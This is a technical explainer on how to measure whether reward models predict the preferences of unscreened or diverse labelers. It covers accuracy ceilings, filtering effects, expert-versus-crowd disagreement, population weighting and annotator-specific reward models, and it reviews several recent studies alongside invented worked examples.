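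Suppose a reward model is 72% accurate on its training labelers and 66% accurate on a new group. If the new labelers agree with each other 60% of the time, their ceiling is between 60% and 72.4%, so the model may already predict them as well as any pooled model could. If they agree 80% of the time, their ceiling is at least 80%, so the model is at least 14 points below it and has failed to learn preferences that most of the new group share.

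Estimating one ceiling for both groups together could hide this failure. If labelers within each group always agree but the two groups always prefer opposite responses, the ceiling is 100% for each group and 50% for an equal mixture. A model trained on the first group that predicts its labels perfectly would get every label from the second group wrong, yet its 50% accuracy on the mixture would equal the ceiling.

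A small held-out gap can be just as misleading. Suppose OpenAI had measured its reward models' accuracy on the unscreened labelers and found 72.4%, the same as on the training labelers, so that the held-out gap was zero. If the unscreened labelers agreed with each other 77.3% of the time on those comparisons, the highest possible accuracy on their labels was at least 77.3%, and the reward models would still have been at least 4.9 points below it.

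## Recruiting labelers who did not pass the screen

A developer who wants to test how well a reward model predicts the preferences of unscreened labelers can recruit many kinds of people. InstructGPT's unscreened labelers were still paid contractors from the same vendors as the training labelers, whereas a member of the public who compares two chatbot responses at home has passed through no filters.

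### Lifting one filter at a time

If a reward model is 70% accurate on screened held-out labelers and 57% accurate on a random sample of the public, the developer can't tell which of the many differences between the two groups caused the drop. The developer learns more by testing several groups on the same comparisons, removing one more filter for each group. The accuracies below are invented.

| Group | Filter lifted | Accuracy | What a drop at this step suggests |
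|---|---|---|---|
| Screened held-out labelers | none | 70% | |
| Same vendor, training and instructions, but no screening test | agreement with the researchers | 68% | The screen selected for tastes or care that other workers lack |
| Same vendor, but asked only which response they prefer | training and instructions | 61% | The model learned the researchers' rules |
| Workers from another vendor | vendor | 60% | The vendor's workers have habits in common |
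| Workers in other countries | country and language | 58% | Tastes differ between places, or some workers misread the responses |
| Members of the public | status as a paid labeler | 57% | Labeling for a living changes how people judge |

More than half of the 13-point drop comes from removing the instructions. A developer who had tested only the first and last groups might well have attributed the drop to the screen.

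To remove the agreement test, the developer can hire everyone who applies and mix the test's comparisons into their ordinary work, without rejecting anyone for their answers. The developer can then measure how the model's accuracy changes for labelers who score below the cutoff. Removing the instructions gives the clearest result, because the developer can randomly choose who receives them. People can't be randomly assigned to a country or an occupation, so the later steps always compare groups that differ in several ways.

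Changing the vendor may reveal little if both vendors have the same entry requirements. Munir and colleagues report that about 60% of potential contributors in emerging economies have only a smartphone, on which most annotation tasks are unusable. Two vendors that require a desktop computer would both exclude them.

Country and language are hard to separate. Munir and colleagues describe a case in which annotators from a region often flagged exaggerated depictions of it as harmful, while outsiders might call them representative. That looks like a real difference in judgment, but someone reading in a second language may also miss a mistake that a native speaker would catch. Translating the responses doesn't fully solve this, because the reward model may score text less reliably in the other language.

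Members of the public who use a chatbot normally judge answers to their own questions. Testing on those judgments changes both the prompts and the labelers, so the users should also judge the same comparisons as the other groups. Accuracy won't necessarily fall, since Munir and colleagues report that volunteers often label specialist data more accurately than paid workers do.

The order of the steps can also affect the size of each drop. People in two countries might apply detailed instructions the same way and disagree only when asked what they like. Changing the country would then make almost no difference before the developer removed the instructions, but a large difference afterward. A developer mainly interested in national differences should therefore test foreign workers both with and without the instructions.

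### Keeping attention checks separate

An attention check tests whether a labeler is reading at all, for example with an item that tells them to choose the second response. The developer should keep these checks for every group. If they are dropped along with the agreement test, random clicking will cause part of any fall in accuracy.

Suppose all the screened held-out labelers pass the attention checks and the reward model is 70% accurate on them. Of 100 unscreened labelers, 85 pass and 15 fail. The model is 68% accurate on those who pass and 50% accurate on those who fail, or 65.3% overall. The gap between screened and unscreened labelers is 4.7 points, but 2.7 of those points come from inattention. Reporting both 68% and 65.3% takes no extra work and keeps readers from mistaking carelessness for a difference in taste.

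The checks must have answers that don't depend on taste. If the researchers picked the right answer to a comparison, it tests whether labelers agree with the researchers, unless one of the responses is obviously broken.

### Experts and crowdworkers on the same comparisons

MultiPref is one of the few public datasets that let researchers compare two labeler pools directly. Two ordinary crowdworkers and two screened domain experts judged each of its comparisons on a five-point scale. Its creators assumed that annotators within a group don't vary. *Whose Gold?* tests that assumption and measures how often the two groups disagree. The crowdworkers may also have passed a screen, so this isn't quite a test of unscreened labelers.

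The two experts disagreed with each other on 50.1% of comparisons, so the assumption that experts agree is clearly wrong, and about half the dataset has no majority expert preference without a rule for resolving disagreements. The main analysis therefore keeps only the 2,885 comparisons on which the two experts agreed with each other and the two crowdworkers also agreed with each other. Experts and crowdworkers gave different labels on 23.6% of these, counting a tie as a label, and chose opposite winners on 9.2%.

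A second dataset, MT-Bench, contains judgments by the benchmark's authors and by experts they recruited. On 246 items where each group was unanimous, the two groups gave different labels on 30.5% and picked opposite winners on 8.5%. This comparison is closer to what a screening test measures, since one group consists of researchers.

The reversals don't by themselves show that experts and crowdworkers want different things. Suppose two pairs of people judge each comparison, and all four come from a single pool in which 80% prefer one response and 20% the other. Both pairs will be unanimous on 46% of comparisons, and on 11% of those they will choose opposite winners by chance. That is slightly more than the 9.2% in MultiPref. To rule out chance, the study would have needed a second pair of experts or crowdworkers to show how often two pairs from the same group reverse each other.

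The models' win rates are better evidence of a lasting difference. Replacing the experts' labels with the crowd's changed the win rates of the six models in MultiPref by between −2.1 and +2.8 percentage points, with a standard deviation of 1.9. Assuming each model appears equally often, chance alone would produce a standard deviation of roughly 1 point, so the two groups' tastes probably differ slightly.

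### Why the rankings still matched

Despite the disagreements, the experts' labels and the crowd's labels ranked the six models in the same order, as did the two sets of labels in MT-Bench. Kendall's τ, which measures how similar two rankings are, was 1.00 in both cases, the maximum.

This can happen because disagreements cancel out, as in the earlier example of two groups with equal win rates. Any remaining difference changes the ranking only if it is larger than the gap between two neighboring models. The gaps in MultiPref were 11.1, 2.9, 2.8, 0.8 and 2.5 points. According to *Whose Gold?*, the pair separated by 0.8 points had a 38% chance of swapping places and happened not to. When the study resampled the comparisons, at least one model changed rank in 28% of the samples.

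Larger rankings are more fragile because the models are closer together. If ten models were evenly spaced over the same range of win rates, there would be an 86% chance that changing the labelers would move at least one of them in the ranking. With twenty models, it would be practically certain. So the perfect match is fairly weak evidence, even about rankings. InstructGPT's unscreened labelers ranked models in much the same order as the training labelers did, but this is also fairly weak evidence because they ranked only a small number of models.

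Reversals between the pools don't cancel out in a test of pairwise accuracy, because each comparison counts separately. It is less clear how much the choice of pool matters when training a reward model. *Whose Gold?* conjectures that reward models inherit the disagreement between labeler pools, but it doesn't train or test any. If the reversals follow no pattern, reward models trained on the two pools could be similar, since random errors in training labels mostly cancel out. If experts disagree with the crowd mainly on responses with factual mistakes, the two models will learn different preferences. A developer could use the labels in MultiPref to find out, by training one reward model on each pool and measuring the accuracy of each model against both pools' labels.

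### Judges that lean toward the crowd

The study did test LLM judges, which are language models prompted to say which of two responses is better. Three open-weight judges each compared 2,500 pairs of responses from MultiPref, with each pair shown in both orders. All three agreed more often with the crowd's majority label than with the experts'.

| Judge | Agreement with experts | Agreement with crowd | Difference |
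|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 46.9% | 53.8% | 6.9 points |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 42.7% | 47.9% | 5.2 points |
| Gemma-4-26B-A4B | 43.2% | 46.9% | 3.7 points |

These figures cover only the comparisons on which a judge gave the same verdict with the responses in either order. Switching the order reversed the first judge's verdict on 44.6% of comparisons and the other two judges' verdicts on about 24%. With all comparisons included, which was the main measure in the study's original plan, the differences shrink to 2.6, 4.3 and 2.2 points, and two of them are hard to distinguish from zero.

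Nobody knows why the judges lean toward the crowd. The study's first explanation was noise in the labels, but if that were right, the most consistent judge should have leaned furthest, and it leaned the least. Another possible explanation, still untested, is that the judges, which are language models, learned the crowd's tastes from preference data supplied by paid crowdworkers.

The result is a warning to any developer who wants to save money by replacing unscreened labelers with an LLM judge. The judge's preferences may be closer to one group's than another's, and the developer would have to ask both groups to find out which. The result can't be transferred to reward models, because a reward model learns from whichever comparisons the developer chooses, and one trained on experts' comparisons might lean toward experts.

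### Experts, students and crowdworkers rating arguments

*Towards a Perspectivist Turn in Argument Quality Assessment* (Romberg, Maurer and colleagues, 2025) compared three groups who had rated the same 304 online debate arguments on a scale from 1 to 3: three experts, about a hundred students new to the subject, and about a hundred crowdworkers. Only some of the students and crowdworkers rated any one argument.

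The researchers didn't train a model. They imagined one that predicts a group's average rating of each argument perfectly, and calculated how far its predictions would be from another group's average ratings. This removes the ordinary failings of a model and leaves only the differences between the people. They also calculated Krippendorff's α, a measure of agreement on which 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect. The results for overall quality were:

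| Raters | Krippendorff's α | Average error of a perfect model moved between the groups |
|---|---|---|
| Experts | 0.44 | |
| Students | 0.23 | |
| Crowdworkers | 0.14 | |
| Experts and students | 0.13 | 0.69 |
| Experts and crowdworkers | 0.18 | 0.43 |
| Students and crowdworkers | 0.08 | 0.48 |

An error of 0.69 is large on a scale with a range of only 2. Some of it could be due to harshness, which doesn't affect which of two arguments a group prefers. But harshness can't explain all of it, because Romberg and colleagues found that experts' and crowdworkers' ratings tended to rise and fall together, while students' ratings were related to those of either other group in an effectively random way.

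The agreement figures suggest that the crowdworkers and the students differed from the experts in different ways. Adding the experts to the crowdworkers raised α from 0.14 to 0.18, as one would expect if the crowdworkers mostly shared the experts' standard but applied it unreliably. Adding the experts to the students lowered α from 0.23 to 0.13. The students agreed with each other fairly often for this task, so they may have had a standard of their own.

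University students were further from the experts here than the crowd was. This is a problem for any developer who assumes that people become less like the researchers as their qualifications decrease, and who therefore treats students as a safe intermediate step between experts and the crowd. With only three experts, part of the distance may reflect their individual quirks, which a perfect model of their average would reproduce.

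### Reward models and public opinion

*Reward Model Perspectives* (Elle, 2025) compares the scores of seven open reward models from 2023 with the opinions of whole populations to find which groups' opinions the scores resemble. One source of opinions is OpinionQA, a set of 493 multiple-choice questions from Pew Research Center surveys of Americans, with answers broken down into 60 demographic groups.

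The reward model scores every possible answer to a question. Elle converts the scores into shares that add up to 100% with the formula

share of answer c = e^(r(c)) / (sum of e^(r) over all the answers)

which for two answers is the Bradley–Terry formula. The alignment between a reward model and a group is then 1 minus the distance between the model's shares and the group's actual answers, divided by the largest possible distance and averaged over all questions. It ranges from 0 to 1.

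The reward model mainly determined how well a group was represented in absolute terms. On PRISM, alignment with all respondents together ranged from 0.732 to 0.930 across reward models. But the ranking of groups by alignment was largely similar from model to model. On OpinionQA, the average rank correlation between two models was 0.67, where 1 would mean identical rankings. The models were closest to people from the American South and people with less formal education, and further from some religious groups and people with more extreme political views.

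A reward model can have high alignment even if it scores the less popular answer higher. Suppose the public divides 55 to 45 on a question with two answers. One reward model scores the less popular answer higher by 0.2, so its shares are 45 and 55 and its alignment is 0.90. Another scores the popular answer higher by 3 points, so its shares are 95 and 5 and its alignment is only 0.60. The measure therefore partly reflects how far apart a model's scores are. A model whose scores are close together will also look more like a divided group than a united one, which may be why groups with strong political views did poorly with every model.

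Pairwise accuracy would avoid this problem because it depends only on which response has the higher score. A developer could calculate it for each demographic group in PRISM, but would have trouble judging whether the results were good. As *Whose Gold?* points out, only one participant judged each conversation, so a developer can't measure how often two people agree on the same item and use that rate to estimate an accuracy ceiling.

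### Weighting labelers to match a population

A developer who can't recruit a representative sample can try to correct an unrepresentative one. In *Democratic Preference Alignment via Sortition-Weighted RLHF*, Sana, Wu and Wells (2026) borrow a method from citizens' assemblies, which choose their members by a lottery with quotas. They started with 1,394 people who had rated responses in the PRISM dataset, and set quotas to match American adults on ethnicity, religion, marital status, education, employment, gender and age. The largest panel that could fill the quotas had 145 members.

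They trained language models on three versions of the data. The first weighted all 57,750 comparisons equally. The second included only the 5,737 comparisons from a single panel drawn by the lottery. The third included everyone's comparisons but weighted each person by their chance of being drawn, so that people from scarce groups counted for more. They then had GPT-5.2 rank the models' answers to 3,000 questions by how well the answers followed 75 principles. The principles came from an earlier project in which about 1,000 Americans proposed and voted on rules for AI.

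For the largest model (8 billion parameters), the panel version beat the unweighted version in 61.8% of comparisons, while the weighted version beat it in only 52.0% (95% interval 50.6% to 53.4%).

The difference between those two results is puzzling because Sana and colleagues prove that the weighted version minimizes the same quantity that the panel version minimizes on average over all the panels the lottery could draw. If representativeness were the main cause of the improvement, the two should have done about equally well. Something else must explain most of the panel's advantage, perhaps luck in the one panel drawn, or that a fixed number of training steps repeats a small dataset many more times. But when the researchers retrained the panel version with fewer steps, the order of the models stayed the same. Only 56 of the 145 panel members had taken part from the United States, so matching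 the quotas didn't produce a sample of Americans.

The experiment also has no separate reward model, since the researchers trained the language models directly on the comparisons. Even so, a developer could use the same kind of weights in a test on held-out labelers. Suppose a reward model is 72% accurate on 80 labelers under 35 and 64% accurate on 20 older ones. Its unweighted accuracy is 70.4%. If only 30% of the product's users are under 35, the weighted figure is

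0.3 × 72% + 0.7 × 64% = 66.4%

This estimate is better for those users but less certain, because it depends heavily on 20 people. If accuracy varies equally within both age groups, it is about as uncertain as an unweighted estimate from 39 labelers.

Weighting can't correct for a screen that selects labelers who agree with the researchers. If the 20 older labelers passed such a screen, giving them more weight still leaves out the views of older people who failed it. A weighted figure represents a population only if the labelers in each group are reasonably typical of that group.

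### What filtering removes

Developers have good reason to filter labelers, since careless labels in the test data lower a reward model's measured accuracy. A developer might reasonably want to check the labels of Romberg and colleagues' crowdworkers, for example, because they agreed with each other so little.

The objection to filtering labelers by agreement is that it removes minority views along with careless work. Munir and colleagues argue that the usual measures of reliability make this worse, because a project can raise its agreement score just by removing people who disagree with the rest. They cite research in which 42% of experiments excluded minorities by dropping small demographic categories before the analysis. In other research they cite, changing who was on a panel of annotators changed 14% of decisions about whether a text was toxic. Their review is openly critical of filtering,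 and neither figure measures how much careless work the same filters caught.

Agreement is a common criterion for choosing annotators. Among 103 datasets on argument quality, Romberg and colleagues found 18 whose creators chose annotators for their consistency with experts, and three whose creators excluded annotators who were inconsistent with their peers. They criticize these exclusions for treating diversity itself as an error.

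A developer can avoid much of this conflict by choosing a filter that people with unusual tastes can pass. In the invented population described earlier, people with different tastes and people who took less care failed the screen with the same score. If they judged the same comparisons twice without remembering their answers, those with different tastes would repeat their choices 82% of the time and the careless ones 55%. A cutoff of 70% on repeated comparisons would keep the people with different tastes and remove most of the careless work. The developer would have to swap the order of the responses the second time, because otherwise someone who always clicked the left one would get a perfect score.

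Readers of a published result often can't tell which filters the researchers used. *Who Annotates in NLP?* (Kunilovskaya, Bhatia and colleagues, 2026) used a language model to extract details of 2,667 annotation tasks from 1,603 language technology papers. The papers reported some filtering of the finished annotations for 28.1% of tasks in 2018–2021 and 23.9% in 2022–2025. Reported screening of crowdworkers fell from 24.3% to 17.9% of all tasks because crowdsourcing became much rarer. Among tasks that used crowdworkers, reported screening rose from about half to between 64% and 72%, depending on whether mixed groups of annotators count.

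The unreported share may include many projects that filtered labelers and didn't mention it. The category is broad, ranging from attention checks to the removal of low-quality annotators, so a paper that reports filtering may not reveal whether the filter removed inattentive labelers or dissenting ones. Two people independently checked the same papers for any report of filtering, and their agreement was only slightly better than chance (Krippendorff's α = 0.19).

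## Using annotator-specific reward models to find stable disagreement

A developer can find out how much of labelers' disagreement is lasting by having them judge the same comparisons twice, but that takes a new round of labeling. Existing data may be enough if the developer instead uses an annotator-specific reward model, whose score depends on who is judging. The developer trains it on comparisons marked with each labeler's identity and checks whether it predicts the same people's choices on other comparisons better than a pooled reward model does. Random mistakes can't produce an improvement because they don't help predict a person's next choice. If knowing who is judging really does improve the predictions, some of the disagreement must come from stable preferences, or at least from stable habits such as favoring the longer response.

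### How much a labeler's identity can add

Barreto and colleagues describe prediction as a game in which a player guesses which of two responses a randomly drawn person prefers. The player guesses either before or after finding out who the person is. Let q be the probability that a particular person chooses the first response. A player who knows the person can be right with probability max(q, 1 − q). A player who doesn't can use only the average of q over the population. Barreto and colleagues point out that

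average of max(q, 1 − q) ≥ max(average of q, 1 − average of q)

The right-hand side is the pooled accuracy ceiling for that comparison. Knowing who the person is can't lower the best possible accuracy, because the player can ignore that information.

In their example, 51% of people prefer one answer and 49% prefer the other, so choosing the more popular answer for everyone is right 51% of the time. If each person's preference is firm, a player who knows the person can be right every time. But if every person has the same 51% chance of choosing the first answer, knowing the person doesn't help.

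Annotator-specific models can also have the same pairwise accuracy as a shared model when labelers do differ. Suppose three labelers choose the first response with probabilities of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.5. A single guess for everyone is right 66.7% of the time, and so are separate guesses for each labeler, because no labeler favors the second response. If the probabilities are 0.9, 0.9 and 0.2, a single guess is still right 66.7% of the time, but separate guesses are right 86.7% of the time. A gain in pairwise accuracy therefore reveals only disagreements in which labelers lean opposite ways. To detect differences in how strongly labelers lean the same way, a developer should also compare the two models' average loss, which depends on the predicted probabilities.

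The inequality concerns the best possible predictions, and trained models can do worse. An annotator-specific model has more to learn, so with little data it can be less accurate than a pooled one. Barreto and colleagues show that if everyone has the same preferences, the extra flexibility can't improve the best possible predictions and generally means more comparisons are needed to reach them.

### Shared features and personal weights

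Few labelers supply enough comparisons to train a separate reward model for each of them. Barreto and colleagues instead divide the reward model into a large part that everyone shares and a small part for each person:

1. Take a language model and replace its last layer with one that outputs several numbers for each response, called reward features, instead of a single score.
2. Give each training labeler a list of weights, one per feature. The labeler's score for a response is the sum of each feature multiplied by its weight.
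3. Train the features and all the weights together on everyone's comparisons, using each row's labeler identifier to select the right weights.
4. For a new labeler, freeze the features, collect a few comparisons and fit only that person's weights.
5. Measure pairwise accuracy on other comparisons by the same person.

Labeler h's score is r_h = w_h · φ, where φ is the list of features and w_h is the list of weights. Step 4 fits the weights by ordinary logistic regression, which is quick and can't get stuck on a solution that is only locally best.

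Suppose a model has learned two features that happen to match a summary's coverage and accuracy. It might score the two summaries of the wedding post like this:

| | Coverage | Accuracy | Score with weights 2 and 1 | Score with weights 1 and 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summary A | 0.9 | 0.4 | 2.2 | 2.1 |
| Summary B | 0.3 | 0.8 | 1.4 | 2.7 |

A labeler with weights of 2 and 1 cares more about coverage, and the model gives them a 69% chance of choosing A. For a labeler with weights of 1 and 3, the same features give a 35% chance.

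Real features don't come with names, and a person's weights aren't a reliable list of their values. Shenfeld, Faltings and colleagues (2025) use much the same design in *Language Model Personalization via Reward Factorization* and note that many combinations of features and weights give identical predictions. For example, doubling a feature and halving everyone's weight on it leaves the predictions unchanged. The model can't separate people who differ if it has too few features, and with too many it may effectively become a separate reward model for each training labeler.

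In *LoRe*, Bose, Xiong and colleagues (2025) also combine shared reward functions with personal weights. In their experiments, they freeze an existing reward model and learn only a simple transformation of its internal representation of each response. The weights can't be negative and must add up to 1. If most people like jokes and one person dislikes them, the model can't give that person a negative weight on jokes, so it needs a shared function that rewards responses without jokes.

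### Learning to adapt and borrowing from similar people

With only a few comparisons from a new person, the fitted weights depend heavily on where the fitting starts. *One Adapts to Any* (Cai, Li and colleagues, 2026) addresses this with meta-learning, which means training a model to adapt well. Its method, Meta Reward Modeling (MRM), treats each training labeler as a new person. It starts from a common set of weights, adjusts them using a tenth of the labeler's comparisons and measures the error on the other nine tenths. It then changes the starting weights and the shared reward functions to make that error smaller after the next adjustment. Labelers who remain hard to predict count for more in this update. In an experiment on PRISM, removing the meta-learning lowered accuracy on new people from 64.9% to 63.1%.

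*CoPL* (Choi, Cho and colleagues, 2025) adapts collaborative filtering, a technique from recommendation systems. It builds a network that links each person to the responses they preferred and the ones they rejected. Two people who never judged the same response can still be connected through a third person who shares some judged responses with each of them. From these links, the method calculates a list of numbers for each person, and people with similar choices get similar lists. A new person gets an average of the lists of people who liked some of the same responses, weighted toward those whose predicted choices best match the new person's examples. This requires no fitting for the new person, but it does require other people who liked the same responses. There would be none in the original PRISM data, because its participants didn't judge each other's conversations.

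### Results on real and simulated people

In the table below, "seen" accuracy is measured on new comparisons by training labelers, and "unseen" accuracy is measured on held-out labelers who each supplied a few examples. The examples column gives the number per seen labeler, then per unseen labeler. TL;DR is the set of Reddit summaries from Stiennon and colleagues' earlier project.

| Study and data | Who judged | Examples per person | Pooled model, seen / unseen | Annotator-specific model, seen / unseen |
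|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bose and colleagues, TL;DR | 20 seen and 20 unseen real people | 100 / 50 | 60.0% / 60.0% | 65.0% / 66.2% |
| Same | same | 150 / 50 | 63.2% / 64.3% | 66.2% / 66.7% |
| Same, PRISM | 643 seen and 643 unseen real people | 3.84 / 3.87 | 64.0% / 61.0% | 71.0% / 71.0% |
| Cai and colleagues, TL;DR | 20 seen and 20 unseen real people | 100 / 50 | 67.8% / 67.8% | 68.7% / 69.0% |
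| Same | same | 150 / 50 | 68.1% / 68.2% | 69.0% / 69.5% |
| Same, PRISM | 1,287 real people, half of them unseen | about 3 dialogues each | 64.3% / 64.2% | 64.8% / 64.9% |
| Choi and colleagues, two tastes | simulated people | 8 / 8 | 61.8% / 62.8% | 63.8% / 63.9% |
| Same, four tastes | simulated people | 16 / 16 | 56.2% / 55.7% | 62.6% / 61.6% |
| Barreto and colleagues, 13 likes or dislikes | 500 unseen simulated people | 10 from each unseen person | charted | about 70% on unseen people |
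| Same, stand-ins | 8 or 10 reward models in place of people | 50 from the unseen model | charted | charted, equal or higher in most cases |

The simulated results show that the methods can find stable preferences that researchers built into the data. Each of Barreto and colleagues' simulated people likes or dislikes 13 measurable properties of a response, such as its length or its number of adverbs. In their experiment with reward models as stand-ins for people, they removed every comparison on which two or fewer models disagreed with the majority. This left unusually divisive comparisons, so the gains don't show how much ordinary labelers disagree.

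The results on real people conflict. Bose and colleagues found that, for unseen people, LoRe beat the pooled model by 6.2 and 2.4 points on TL;DR and by 10 points on PRISM. When Cai and colleagues reran LoRe, it gained only 0.8 and 0.6 points on TL;DR and was 1.1 points less accurate than the pooled model on PRISM.

Much of the conflict on TL;DR comes from the pooled models. The weaker of Cai and colleagues' two pooled models was 67.8% accurate, higher than any of Bose and colleagues' figures for LoRe. Both teams apparently started from the same off-the-shelf reward model, but before any training on these labelers it scored 62.6% in one study and about 57% in the other, so they must have prepared the data or the model's input differently. On PRISM, the two pooled models were equally accurate on seen people, and the conflict comes from the personalized models. PAL, an older personalized method,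 also fell from 70.8% on seen people to 61.7% in the rerun, so the discrepancy isn't limited to LoRe. A gain of 10 points from fewer than four examples per person would be remarkable and deserves suspicion until someone reproduces it.

MRM gains 0.7 to 1.3 points on unseen people. (The table omits Cai and colleagues' best figures, which are slightly higher, because they come from a version that also starts from a newer reward model.) The gains are probably real for these datasets, since they appear in all three tests. But each result averages 20 random splits of the same people, which is weak evidence about how the gain would vary with another 40 labelers.

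Shenfeld and colleagues tested their method on 28 volunteers. Each volunteer made 15 comparisons that the researchers used to fit weights, then 15 more between a default answer by GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, and a version tailored to those weights. The volunteers chose the tailored answer 67% of the time (95% interval 57.4% to 76.6%). This is a win rate, not a pairwise accuracy. It also doesn't show that the tailoring had to match the person, because volunteers might have preferred an answer tailored to someone else just as often. Showing them such answers would have been a simple way to test this.

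### The best scores on Personalized RewardBench

Ma, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Personalized RewardBench*, test whether reward models can pick the answer that suits a particular person. Each of their 2,830 test cases contains one person's question and two answers written by a language model. One answer follows a list of things the person wanted to see covered, and the other avoids them. Gemini-3-Flash, a Google model, had the highest accuracy in all three subject areas, without any information about the person:

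| Subject | Best accuracy | Accuracy of the same model when given the person's list |
|---|---|---|
| Arts and entertainment | 72.4% | 97.8% |
| Lifestyle and personal development | 75.9% | 99.1% |
| Society and culture | 75.5% | 98.6% |

Ma and colleagues attribute the remaining gap of more than 20 points to personal preferences. But the benchmark has only one question per person and one person per question, so it can't show whether someone else would have preferred the other answer. The preferred answers were also somewhat better in general, with human raters giving them average helpfulness scores of 4.89 to 4.97 out of 5, compared with 4.30 to 4.55 for the rejected ones. The benchmark usefully tests whether a model can apply a person's stated wishes, but not whether it can learn them from that person's comparisons.

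The result of this diagnostic can depend on the size of the model. Ma and colleagues trained five kinds of reward model on two sizes of Meta's Llama and tested whether adding a description of the user improved accuracy. It did in 12 of 15 combinations of method and subject with the larger Llama, but in only 5 with the smaller one, even though the people and the answers were the same.

### Why a small gain is hard to interpret

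A small gain might mean that people hardly disagree, or that the model failed to learn how they disagree. Choi and colleagues show how badly a developer could be misled, using a simulation in which half of the people put helpfulness first and the other half put honesty first. The smaller of the two pooled models was right on 74.5% of the comparisons where the two halves agreed and 49.9% where they disagreed. Its overall accuracy of 61.8% implies that the halves disagreed on about half of all comparisons.

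Perfect annotator-specific models would therefore gain about 26 points over a perfect pooled model. But when Choi and colleagues trained a separate reward model for each half, using the simulated people's true tastes and all available labels, accuracy rose by only 2.7 points, to 64.5%. They suspect that their small language model missed subtle differences between responses. With a larger one, the gain was 4.8 points. A developer who saw a gain of 2.7 points on real labelers might easily conclude that the labelers mostly agreed.

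Too few examples per person can also hide disagreement. In the earlier invented population with different tastes, perfect annotator-specific models would gain 9.6 points. Suppose a developer already knows which comparisons are contested and what the two tastes are, and only has to infer each new person's taste from four examples. Because 30% of comparisons are contested, 24% of people (0.7⁴) will have judged no contested comparison, and the developer will misjudge some of the others because of labeling mistakes. Even with the best possible guesses, accuracy would be 86.1%, a gain of only 5.7 points. A real model would also have to learn the tastes, so its gain would be smaller still. MRM's gain of 0.7 points on PRISM is thus compatible with a lot of stable disagreement.

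The people a model predicts worst don't necessarily have unusual tastes, because a model can do badly on some people by chance. On PRISM, MRM was only 37.9% accurate on the worst-predicted tenth of unseen people, which is worse than guessing. But if a model had a 65% chance of being right on every comparison, regardless of the person, and each person had ten test comparisons, its accuracy on the worst-predicted tenth would still be about 37%. To identify people with unusual tastes, a developer would need to find the people the model predicts worst on one set of comparisons, then check that it also does badly on another set by the same people.

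### What "unseen" means here

InstructGPT's held-out labelers supplied no comparisons before the test, whereas unseen people in the studies above usually supply some first. Cai and colleagues define unseen users as people who are absent from training but provide a few preference examples during the test phase. Without those examples, an annotator-specific model would have to use the same default weights for every new person, which would in effect make it a pooled model.

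LoRe's 66.2% on unseen TL;DR labelers therefore isn't comparable with InstructGPT's 69.6%. The pooled models in the same studies offer a closer comparison. In Cai and colleagues' TL;DR experiment with 100 examples per person, the pooled model was 67.8% accurate on both seen and unseen people, though the result on unseen people may be slightly too high if the same Reddit posts appear on both sides of the split. Accounting for the labeler still improved accuracy by about a point on each group, so the lack of a gap doesn't show that the labelers all had the same preferences.

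The TL;DR labelers are also an unusual group, because OpenAI recruited them and trained them to agree with its researchers. Bose and colleagues then excluded anyone with fewer than 50 annotations, which left 40 people. Any stable disagreement among them remained despite that training, so people who hadn't been trained this way could well differ much more.

PRISM has a more varied group, with 1,500 participants from 75 countries, but differences between its participants are hard to separate from differences between the topics they discussed. Suppose one participant talks to chatbots only about politics and another only about cooking. Weights fitted to the first person's examples may predict that person's later choices well because they suit conversations about politics, even if both people would choose the same response in every conversation. To rule this out, several people have to judge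 the same comparisons. Shenfeld and colleagues found too little overlap in PRISM for their method, so they had language models simulate users and supply the missing judgments. Their results on PRISM are therefore partly about simulated people.

### Why the data must include identities

Many preference datasets don't record who made each choice. A developer can still estimate what share of people prefer each response. But *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* (Halpern, Procaccia and colleagues, 2025) points out that infinitely many mixtures of individual preferences would produce the same shares. Collecting more data of the same kind therefore can't identify which mixture is the actual one.

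Suppose 60% of labelers choose the short answer to one question and 60% choose the casual answer to another. The same people may have chosen both, or only a third of those who chose the short answer may have also chosen the casual one. It's also possible that nobody has a firm preference and every labeler has a 60% probability of choosing the short answer and a 60% probability of choosing the casual one. An annotator-specific model could greatly improve predictions if the preferences are firm, but not if everyone has the same 60% probability. The developer can't tell these cases apart without knowing which labeler made each choice.

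Halpern and colleagues train a small set of weighted reward models to match the split among labelers on each comparison, without trying to recover each labeler's preferences. If 60% of labelers prefer the short answer, the aim is for models with 60% of the total weight to score it higher. This can keep minority preferences from disappearing into an average, but a developer can't use it to find out whether a particular labeler's preferences are stable.

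Identities alone aren't enough either. Each person needs some comparisons for fitting the weights and others for testing them.

### Controls for the diagnostic

An annotator-specific model comes with extra data and flexibility, either of which could explain a gain, so a developer should rule them out before attributing the gain to stable preferences. Suppose a developer trains four models and tests them on the same new comparisons by held-out labelers. The accuracies in this example are invented.

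| Model | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Pooled, trained only on the training labelers | 66% |
| Pooled, with the held-out labelers' examples added to training | 68% |
| Annotator-specific, with shuffled identities | 68% |
| Annotator-specific, with true identities | 71% |

The annotator-specific model seems to gain 5 points, but 2 of them come from the added examples. This can happen even if the held-out labelers all agree. If they all like shorter responses than the training labelers do, examples from any one of them will help to predict the rest. Bose and colleagues' pooled model got no examples from unseen people, so their gains on unseen people could come partly from the added examples. The gains on seen people are a fairer comparison, because both kinds of model train on the same data. On TL;DR, these gains were 5.0 and 3.0 points for LoRe in Bose and colleagues' tests, and 0.9 points for MRM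 in both of Cai and colleagues' tests.

To shuffle identities, the developer randomly reassigns the labelers' identifiers across the existing comparisons and choices, keeping the number of examples per identifier the same. Each identifier's examples then come from a mixture of people. The developer retrains the same model on the shuffled data and tests it on the same comparisons as before. Both versions are equally flexible and have the same amount of data, so any advantage of the true identities must come from information about who was judging. Repeating the shuffle 19 times gives a simple significance test, because if identities carried no information, the true ones would beat all 19 shuffled versions only one time in 20.

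The developer should shuffle identities only among labelers who worked on similar prompts under the same instructions. Otherwise the true identities may give better predictions than the shuffled ones because they indicate the topic or the version of the instructions. The test also can't distinguish tastes from stable habits such as clicking the left response, so the developer should randomize the order of the responses and keep it out of the model's input.

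Barreto and colleagues ran a similar control. They trained a pooled reward model without identities, then fitted its last layer to each new simulated person using the same ten examples that their own method received. The fitted model did no better than the unfitted one. The gain therefore required learning from identities during training as well as the new people's examples. Running the same control on the TL;DR labelers would be a useful check on the results for real people.

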